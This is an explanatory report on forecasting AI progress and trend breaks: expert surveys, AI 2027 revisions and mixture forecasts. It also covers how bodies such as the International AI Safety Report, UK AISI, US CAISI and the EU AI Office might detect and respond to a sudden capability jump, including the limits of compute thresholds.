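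Forecasts that growth will slow can also be wrong. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that growth would level off. The next model's time horizon was well above their curve, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The same post describes years of forecasts that wrongly predicted solar power would soon stop accelerating. Growth must slow eventually, but a curve fitted to data from before the slowdown contains little information about when.

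Small errors in a growth rate also become large errors in a date. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times more effective compute than today's models. Reaching that level would take 20 years if effective compute grew 4x a year, but 12 years if it grew 10x a year. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough effective compute to train AGI, using guesses based partly on the human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of her assumptions held up, but that her central date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

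### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis.

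Their median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2042. The median had been 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. When asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, they gave a median of 2098. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, so the 56-year gap suggests that the answers depend more on the wording than on any forecast of the technology. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 survey, found an even wider gap of 69 years, with a median of 2116 for occupations.

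The survey's sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew from. The answers were more than 18 months old when published and predate most of the progress in reasoning models. The median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof.

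Researchers have done better at forecasting narrow tasks in the near future. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, compared the 2016 answers with events. By his count, the experts had expected nine milestones to be reached by the time of his comparison, and ten were. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.19, where lower is better and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Moving all the experts' dates later or sooner by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse, so they had no strong bias in either direction.

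### Panels and tournaments

Forecasting panels can include superforecasters, people who have predicted world events unusually accurately in past tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

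The institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since summer 2025. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared its forecasts and his own with what happened. The figures below come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

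| Question | LEAP forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below 32% for most panellists | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

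According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts came closer. A good record of forecasting geopolitics may not help much with AI. Governments and borders usually change little in a year, so betting on the status quo works well there, but it works badly for a quantity that doubles every few months.

LEAP's long-range forecasts are still far more cautious than its critics'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives this century. The definition is demanding, since AI must outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Question framing may also affect LEAP's results. In the discussion of titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP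 survey*, one reader argued that the baseline scenario in a LEAP question was already more optimistic about AI than panellists might have been if asked an open-ended question.

A less formal survey did better on benchmarks. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their median forecasts of 88% for SWE-bench Verified and 62% for Cybench were almost the same as the extrapolations by Pimpale and colleagues. For RE-Bench, their median of 1.1 was far closer than the extrapolation to the actual score of 1.13. On FrontierMath they forecast 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%.

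Part of this accuracy came from late information. OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that o3's reported 24% on FrontierMath was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents gave higher forecasts. The accuracy of the final median therefore shows that people adjusted quickly after a break in the trend, but not that they predicted it.

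The same people did worse on questions about risk. Their median forecasts were a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' cybersecurity capabilities, 65% for their autonomy and 30% for their usefulness in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are a very small test.

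### AI 2027 and its revisions

A scenario links many predictions in one story, so it is unlikely to come true as a whole. If ten independent predictions each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. But a detailed story can reveal consequences that separate questions miss, and it gives critics many specific claims to check.

The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes month by month how a fictional company might automate its own research and build superhuman AI. The team drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Many readers took the scenario to mean that 2027 was more likely than not.

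Todd cites an assessment by AI Futures Project, the group Daniel Kokotajlo leads, that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, something the scenario placed 18 months after publication would take 20 to 26 months. The group was grading its own work, and the result depends on which predictions are counted. The scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. He acknowledges that Kokotajlo's team had warned of a gap between benchmark tasks and real ones.

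AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's model behind AI 2027 had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. In August 2026 the group shortened its timelines slightly and said it felt somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The assumption that had lengthened their timelines a year earlier now looked doubtful.

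They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously put a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Several methods lie behind it:

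| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

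The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use the same few months of data from one company. The February date comes from the small fraction of model runs that matched METR's estimate, which were runs the team had considered very unlikely. When the team also required the runs to show a 1.2x speed-up in May, the date moved later. The team published quickly, called its analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary, and reached no firm conclusion.

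A low prior probability is a reason to question the new evidence as well as the old model. METR acknowledged that total acceleration could be as low as 1.3x, and its figure for AI's share was a guess. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, said the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

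Other forecasters who expect fast progress have changed their estimates less. Eli Lifland's own median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, but Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that one arrives in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and thinks they should have changed their minds months earlier, based on evidence already public.

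### Halfway between two slopes

Todd predicted faster progress than most, but several of his forecasts were still too slow. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and 97% only in 2030. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. His forecast that the 80% time horizon would reach 6 hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October.

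He traces much of the error to early 2025, when nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Epoch estimates, for example, that its capabilities index rose 8.3 points a year on the old trend and 15.5 on the new one, which would mean a gain of about 17 or 31 points over two years. A halfway forecast is 24, which is 7 points from either. Models usually land within about 5 points of their trend, so a forecaster who gave a range of 19 to 29 would probably have been wrong whichever trend continued.

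If both slopes are equally likely and a forecaster must give one number, the average minimises the expected squared error. But it is a mistake to treat the average as the most likely outcome and put a narrow range around it. A forecaster also has to move off the midpoint as evidence comes in. Todd says he had corrected this by the end of 2025, about when it was clear from the index whether the slope had changed lastingly or there had been a single jump.

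Todd's other mistake was to think about progress in percentage points. Going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer. Even measured in doublings of the odds, FrontierMath scores rose in bursts. They went from 2% to 24% with OpenAI's reported score for o3, almost four doublings at once. The following year added about one more doubling, and the first nine months of 2026 added about four and a half. These steps are approximate because the test set-ups differed, but no steady rate would have predicted them well.

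### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of change. The 421 AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and economic indicators. Todd found that AI company leaders were usually somewhat too optimistic, and that developments they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

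Most forecasters expected the wider economy to change slowly, and so far they have been right. Todd and most of the panel predicted no large effect on GDP or employment, and he sees none. The main exception is AI companies' revenue. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. Todd's median forecast for the end of 2026 is $225 billion, which may be an overcorrection.

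Naam objects that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark. These tasks also suit reinforcement learning best, so scoring forecasters mainly on benchmarks rewards whoever expected the fastest progress, even if they were badly wrong about ordinary work. Lifland and Ege Erdil, for instance, disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and according to Epoch AI a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark progress matters.

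Forecasters' misses are also correlated. FrontierMath scores, coding test scores and time horizons all rose partly because reasoning training worked, so someone who underestimated it in 2025 would have been wrong on many questions for the same reason. Forecasters' scores over these eighteen months mostly reflect how they handled a single acceleration. Someone who always expects acceleration would have scored as well as someone who understood this one.

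### Giving a break its own probability

Instead of one line with an error range, a forecaster can list several cases and give each a probability. This is called a mixture forecast:

P(outcome) = w₁ × P(outcome in case 1) + w₂ × P(outcome in case 2) + …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the probabilities of the cases and add up to 1. Suppose the best ECI score is 165, the trend is 14 points a year, and a government wants to know the chance of reaching 200 within two years. The table uses illustrative weights and assumes that any break happens immediately and that the two-year gain has a standard error of 4 points in each case.

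| Case | Weight | Expected gain in 2 years | Chance of reaching 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 70% | 28 | 4% |
| Jump worth one year, then the old slope | 10% | 42 | 96% |
| Slope doubles | 10% | 56 | almost 100% |
| Slope halves | 10% | 14 | almost 0% |

The total is about 22%, more than five times the chance if the trend continues. Nearly nine-tenths of that total comes from the two upward breaks. Averaging the four cases into a single line gives a gain of 31 points and, with the same error, a 15% chance. The difference is greater for more extreme outcomes. The mixture gives a 12% chance of reaching 210, while the averaged line gives almost no chance. If the slope doubles only after 18 months, the chance of reaching 200 in that case falls from almost certain to about 50%.

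The weights are the weakest part, because the ECI record has only one clear change of slope in a little under five years. Taken literally, that gives a 34% chance of another within two years. But one event fits a wide range of underlying rates, and the 90% range for that chance runs from about 2% to 86%. Forecasters therefore also have to use judgement, which they can gather in a structured way. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. Such answers show in advance which developments would change a forecaster's weights.

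After each new score, the forecaster multiplies each case's weight by how likely the score would be in that case, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose that after six months the best score is 179, exactly what a doubled slope would predict, and that single scores typically miss their trend by 3 points. The chance that the slope has doubled rises from 10% to about 66%, and the chance that the old trend continues falls from 70% to 30%. If the score is 172 instead, the chance that the old trend continues rises to about 92%.

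A forecaster should also reserve some probability for the model itself being wrong. Suppose that in August someone gave the AI Futures model an 85% chance of being right, and thought that if it was wrong there was a 30% chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November. The overall chance of the speed-up would have been about 8%, instead of the model's 4%. If the speed-up then happened, the chance that the model was wrong would rise from 15% to about 57%. To forecast 2027, the forecaster would then do better to build a different model than to pick out the few runs of the old one that fit the new data.

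## What governments and international bodies do to anticipate breaks

Public bodies that advise governments on AI now tend to describe several possible paths to 2030 instead of giving one forecast. Most of them work from public evidence, so they would learn late about a break inside a company. A few of them test models before release. Of the bodies discussed here, only the European Commission has legal powers that a formal warning can trigger, and it may choose not to use them.

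### The International AI Safety Report

Independent experts write the *International AI Safety Report* with the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. In the first full edition, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) judged that large, broad improvements from sudden algorithmic advances are "rare but cannot be ruled out". Past breakthroughs are too few to extrapolate from, and statistical studies of benchmark records, such as Erdil and Sevilla's, offer only suggestive evidence that big jumps are unlikely.

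They also expected a delay between a discovery and its effect on models. If AI needed a major conceptual breakthrough to overcome its current limits, they thought it could take many years.

Writing on the International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced its first results for o3 before the report was published in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the project, added a note saying that o3 had done well on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had recently thought out of reach. He took this as evidence that progress might stay fast or accelerate, and warned readers that AI had gained capabilities since the report's risk assessments were written.

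The team responded to this pace by publishing shorter Key Updates between editions, starting in October 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the Transformer article that introduced the first update, noted that reasoning models had gone from a recent development with uncertain implications to everyday tools in those nine months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out four paths to 2030, which it takes from the OECD: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the slowest, AI systems can do tasks that take people hours but still need close support, while in the fastest they match or surpass people at cognitive work. Each path has a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots, while DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 as new techniques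 arrived. These parallels make the paths easier to imagine, but they aren't evidence of how likely each path is, because each parallel was chosen to fit its path.

The 2026 edition gives one explicit probability of a break, from a pilot study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts' was already 20%.

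Progress soon outpaced the report's central projection. The projection assumed that the length of tasks AI completes with 80% success would double every seven months, reaching several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in the spring of 2026, months after publication. The report's four paths easily cover that outcome, but a ministry that planned around the central projection would have been about a year behind.

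The report's main limitation is that its experts depend on what companies disclose, and publishing more often would not fix this. The experts say that systems companies use only internally are especially hard for outsiders to understand, and METR later found most of the evidence for Anthropic's acceleration in such systems. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so nobody has to act when it warns of a possible break.

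The UN has set up a separate 40-member scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report of July 2026 finds that the institutions needed to independently assess AI's capabilities and risks "remain embryonic", according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The panel also reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Most governments would therefore learn about a break from abroad. The panel plans a fuller report for 2027.

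### How the OECD and the British government build scenarios

The four paths come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises its members on policy. For *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research literature and interviewed nine experts. They then built the paths with standard foresight methods, such as listing the forces that drive progress and scanning for early signs of change. Finally, they extrapolated trends to put numbers on each path. Their evidence runs to October 2025.

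The forecast uses the OECD's own scales to describe capability in nine areas, including language, creativity and physical manipulation. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, with 5 roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 in all nine. In the forecast's scenario of accelerating progress, seven abilities reach 5 by 2030, while physical manipulation and robotic intelligence reach 4.

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios because they consider the future too uncertain. The experts interviewed did expect levels of ability in 2030 that fit the slowing and continuing scenarios, but all of them thought a much wider range was plausible. To decide how much to spend on preparing for each scenario, a ministry would need at least rough odds, such as those in a mixture forecast.

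The scenarios also describe where AI stands in 2030 more than how it gets there. The team notes that progress could stay rapid until 2027 and then plateau. Steady growth over the whole period might lead to the same level but would give governments much more time to respond.

The numbers behind the acceleration scenario were soon out of date. It assumes that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months, the rate METR had published in 2025, the time needed for all the doublings until one takes only d months is

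time = (7 − d) ÷ 0.1

The doubling time would therefore fall to four months after about 30 months, in the spring of 2028. But in January 2026, METR recalculated its trend and estimated that horizons had already been doubling every three months since 2024. For software tasks, the OECD's fastest scenario started well below this trend, which METR measured three months after the scenario's evidence cutoff. The scenario could still prove too fast in its separate claims about social skills and robots.

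Britain's Government Office for Science produced *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) with the UK AI Security Institute and the technology ministry, updating a set of scenarios from 2023. For the original set, more than 70 experts helped identify five important and uncertain factors, such as capability and geopolitics. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, giving 32 combinations. The team removed the self-contradictory ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five most diverse and informative.

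With this method, planners have to consider how several factors interact. AI progress slows in two of the new scenarios, but in one of them widely available models still cause serious disruption. So even with a correct forecast of a downward break, a department would not know whether to expect a quiet few years.

The British office also expects AI's capabilities to keep growing in every scenario, whereas the OECD treats a complete stall as plausible. The British office may have had better evidence, because it published four months later. But it is less careful about the recent trend. It reports in its introduction that the time horizon grew from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling about every three months. GPT-4 had already reached about 4 minutes in March 2023, and counting from then gives a doubling time of almost five months.

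Departments are supposed to test policies against the scenarios by asking whether a plan would still work in each of the five. The Government Office for Science left out any response by the British government so that departments could add their own, and it gave no likelihoods. The first scenarios, from 2023, came out only in April 2025, after reasoning models had already changed the trend.

### The British and American testing centres

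The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can see a break much earlier than the scenario writers can, because it tests the most advanced models itself, some of them before release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. In 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded even that faster trend.

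If models can complete one-hour tasks today, in two years they could complete eight-hour tasks on the old estimate and 34-hour tasks on the new one. An AISI tester who designed a set of tasks to last two years on the old trend would therefore run out of hard ones in about 14 months.

As with the ECI, models can beat a trend line because of a jump, a steeper slope or a lucky result, and AISI's numbers are not yet enough to tell which happened here. But AISI revised its published estimate within months, much sooner than an annual report could have. AISI's access to models depends on agreements with the companies. No British law requires them to hand over a model before release, or to delay the release if AISI finds something alarming.

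The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major models before and after release. It also evaluates foreign models, and in September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's were behind the best American ones, most clearly in software engineering and cybersecurity. Comparisons like this measure how quickly other countries catch up, which matters if a breakthrough spreads.

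The United States once had a legal trigger as well. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, after the government had asked it to limit a preview to "trusted partners" to allow time for capability assessments. Officials had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their cyber capabilities. Requests like these can work faster than any legal procedure, but they depend on which officials are in office and how much a company wants to cooperate. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that the next warning will get the same response.

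### The EU's alerts and forecasting duty

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model belongs in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

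A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Companies reserve computing power long before a large training run, so the Commission can hear about a model while it is still in training. The notice is one of the few early signals that any law guarantees. Officials learn from it how big the model will be, but not whether a new method might make it unusually capable for its size.

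The Act's second source of warnings is a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk group. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model itself, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and in the end restrict the model or take it off the market. Since August 2026, the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

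The Act allows the Commission to act at each step but does not require it to, so an alert creates no duty to investigate. The panel also has no standing access to companies' models. It can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, but it has to know what to ask about. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. If a company made a breakthrough and used the resulting model only to speed up its own research, the panel might have neither the evidence nor a clear legal basis for an alert.

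The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills part of this gap. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and most leading Western developers have signed, although Meta refused. For each kind of systemic risk, a signatory must define tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that they have not yet reached. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company can base it on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers. The company must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

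A probability distribution is much more useful here than a single date. Suppose a company estimates a 70% chance of reaching the next tier in 24 months, a 20% chance of reaching it in 12 because of an upward break, and a 10% chance of reaching it in 48 because of a slowdown. "About two years" would be a fair summary, but it would hide the 20% chance that regulators have only 12 months.

Companies must review the document that contains these estimates at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. Even so, an estimate could go almost a year without being revised. If a company's internal research ran at twice its previous speed throughout that year, the company would reach a tier it had estimated to be 24 months away just as the review was due.

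Regulators cannot easily compare companies' estimates, because each company defines its own tiers. The AI Office receives the full versions, while the public gets at most a summary. This difference matters because a company may be less certain in private than in public, as METR found Anthropic was about how much AI had sped up its research.

### How an algorithmic break undermines a compute threshold

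A FLOP threshold is a proxy for capability, but better algorithms lower the compute needed to reach a given capability. With a compute-equivalent gain of 10x, a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP is as capable as one that used to need 10²⁵, but the EU does not presume that it carries systemic risk. The next table shows how much different kinds of progress would lower the compute needed. The second row assumes that the gain grows with compute as quickly as the transformer's did in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

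| Change in algorithms | Compute needed to match an old model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| A method worth 10x at every scale | 10²⁴ |
| A method worth 10x at 10²⁶ FLOP and less at smaller scales | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Three years of ordinary progress at 3x a year | 4 × 10²³ |
| The same three years plus a method worth 10x at every scale | 4 × 10²² |

A method that makes computation 10x more efficient is plausible. Sanderson and colleagues compare the first transformers with the best earlier machine translation systems. One transformer needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match an English–French system that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of more than 20x, and a larger one achieved about 50x. These figures cover only one task, and the models also differed in other ways. But Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training gave a gain of about 10x, so language models have probably had at least two gains of this size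 in a decade.

The third row matters just as much, because it shows that three years of steady progress, without any break, reduce the threshold's meaning more than one 10x breakthrough does. Post-training reduces it further. Bengio and colleagues point out that even developers with few resources can cheaply improve a finished model, for example by giving it software tools. The EU's count of compute includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, but not the compute a model uses to reason for longer when someone uses it, which also improves its performance.

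The danger comes mainly from developers who catch up with the leading companies and whose models escape the presumption. The leading companies' largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If one of these companies discovered a 10x method, it would most likely use it in a run of that size, well above the threshold. But MIRI estimated that the compute needed to catch up falls 16x a year. At that rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would need less than 10²⁵ after about ten months. DeepSeek-V3 showed that developers who catch up this way can be in countries with little access to the best chips.

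For the same reason, Sanderson and colleagues argue that export controls on chips cannot stop all progress. The controls should have the most effect on methods that help only with enormous amounts of compute, which have often been the most important ones. Sanderson and colleagues want governments to follow research on algorithms as well as hardware.

### Repairing the threshold

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Officials would first have to establish how large the gain in efficiency is, which researchers find difficult even with years of data. The amendment would then take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the EU's member governments objected within three months, a period either can extend to six.

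They would also have to decide which models the threshold should cover. If it is meant for the most advanced models, as the Act's definition suggests, it has to rise as they use more compute. Training compute for the largest models has grown about 5x a year, so the threshold would rise 125-fold in three years. A threshold meant to cover any model that can do something dangerous would have to fall as algorithms improve. At 3x a year, it would fall by a factor of 27 over the same period, and the two thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than 3,000. A break in algorithms makes the choice more urgent because it increases the number of models that are dangerous but no longer among the most advanced.

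Capability tests measure what regulators care about, and they still apply however efficiently a model was trained. The EU already allows them. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools or number of users, although in practice someone has to notice the model first.

Testing happens after training, when the model already exists and could leak. Results depend on the examples and prompts that testers choose, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is hard to show with confidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability. Models produced by a break are also the most likely to complete every task in the existing tests, which then can't measure what else those models can do.

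Rules can also apply to companies instead of models, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 partly works this way. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or have started to. These developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is better for early warning than the EU's approach, because a company that speeds up its own research will see the effects internally first.

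A law that dropped the FLOP condition and was based only on research spending would cover even a very small, efficient model if a large company built it, but it would miss a breakthrough at a small company. That gap is tolerable if most breakthroughs need expensive experiments to confirm them, as Chinchilla's recipe did, but serious if a new method, such as a successor to the transformer, works well enough at small scale for a single start-up to build on it.

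Compute is still the best candidate for a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, while a capability score is available only afterwards. Regulators can also check the compute figure against chips and electricity bills, and the filter spares thousands of small developers from costly tests. A compute threshold works best if crossing it leads only to a closer look, because then setting it too low wastes some testers' time and setting it slightly too high does limited harm. The EU goes further and applies the full set of duties to developers whose models cross its threshold, unless they can show that their model is an exception.

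No single threshold would work for both kinds of break. A breakthrough in chips would put more models above the threshold, so testers would need more staff. After a breakthrough in algorithms, they would need another way to find the dangerous models below it.

### Who would find out, and who would have to act

The bodies that publish the most have the least access to new models, as the table shows.

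| Body | Speed | Access to unreleased models | Effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly, with shorter updates | None of its own | No one has to act |
| OECD | Evidence four months old at publication | None of its own | No one has to act |
| UN panel | Next report due in 2027 | None of its own | No one has to act |
| UK AISI | Revises trends within months | By agreement with companies | No legal duty |
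| US CAISI | Tests individual models | By agreement with companies | No legal duty, but officials have asked companies to limit access |
| EU scientific panel and AI Office | Can raise an alert at any time | Limited before a model reaches the market | The Commission may investigate and give orders |

Suppose a medium-sized company outside the leading group discovers a method in March that cuts training compute tenfold. By June it has used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model as good as an older one that took 8 × 10²⁵, and it releases the model in September. Because the model is below the threshold, the company never has to notify the Commission, and the Code's duty to forecast the next tier does not apply to it. AISI and CAISI can test the model before release only if the company invites them.

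After the release, outside benchmark scores appear within days or weeks, and a member of the scientific panel may notice that the model performs far better than expected for its size. The panel then writes an alert, and the Commission asks for documents and perhaps runs its own tests before deciding whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk group. Meanwhile, people are already using the model. If the company has published the parameters, taking the model off the market would not remove the copies already downloaded. The next International AI Safety Report could describe the method the following February, if it came out before the experts stopped writing.

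The law would work better if one of the leading companies made the same discovery. The company would already have tiers, estimates and a duty to revise them, and by April it would know its old estimate was wrong. It could send the AI Office a revised estimate months before releasing any product. But the Code lets the company judge when its old estimate is no longer adequate, and it does not require the AI Office to share the new one with the British or American governments or anyone else.

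## How researchers, companies and policymakers share early warnings

A break in the trend of AI progress would probably show up first in a company's unreleased models and internal research data, which governments rarely see. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025 but published its findings only on 5 November 2026, 13 months later. An earlier warning would have needed an outsider with access to the data and permission to share the conclusion.

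### What METR could see and what it could publish

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in its May review that the evidence did not adequately support this argument. The staff survey had faults, and Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. Six months later, METR found that AI was probably having something like this effect.

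METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, although it would probably have disagreed based on the original evidence alone. It agreed because by May it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. Later evidence like this is little use for early warning, because it does not exist yet when a company decides whether to use a new model internally.

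METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the published argument also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that readers could not see. The review adds that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

METR had much deeper access for the assessment it carried out between August and October. According to METR's description, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the data included spending on AI agents and records of which staff had contributed to which advances. METR's team met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers it thought knew most about measuring the acceleration. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR had asked for.

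METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, along with the analysis of what might limit further progress and the detailed description of the data. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

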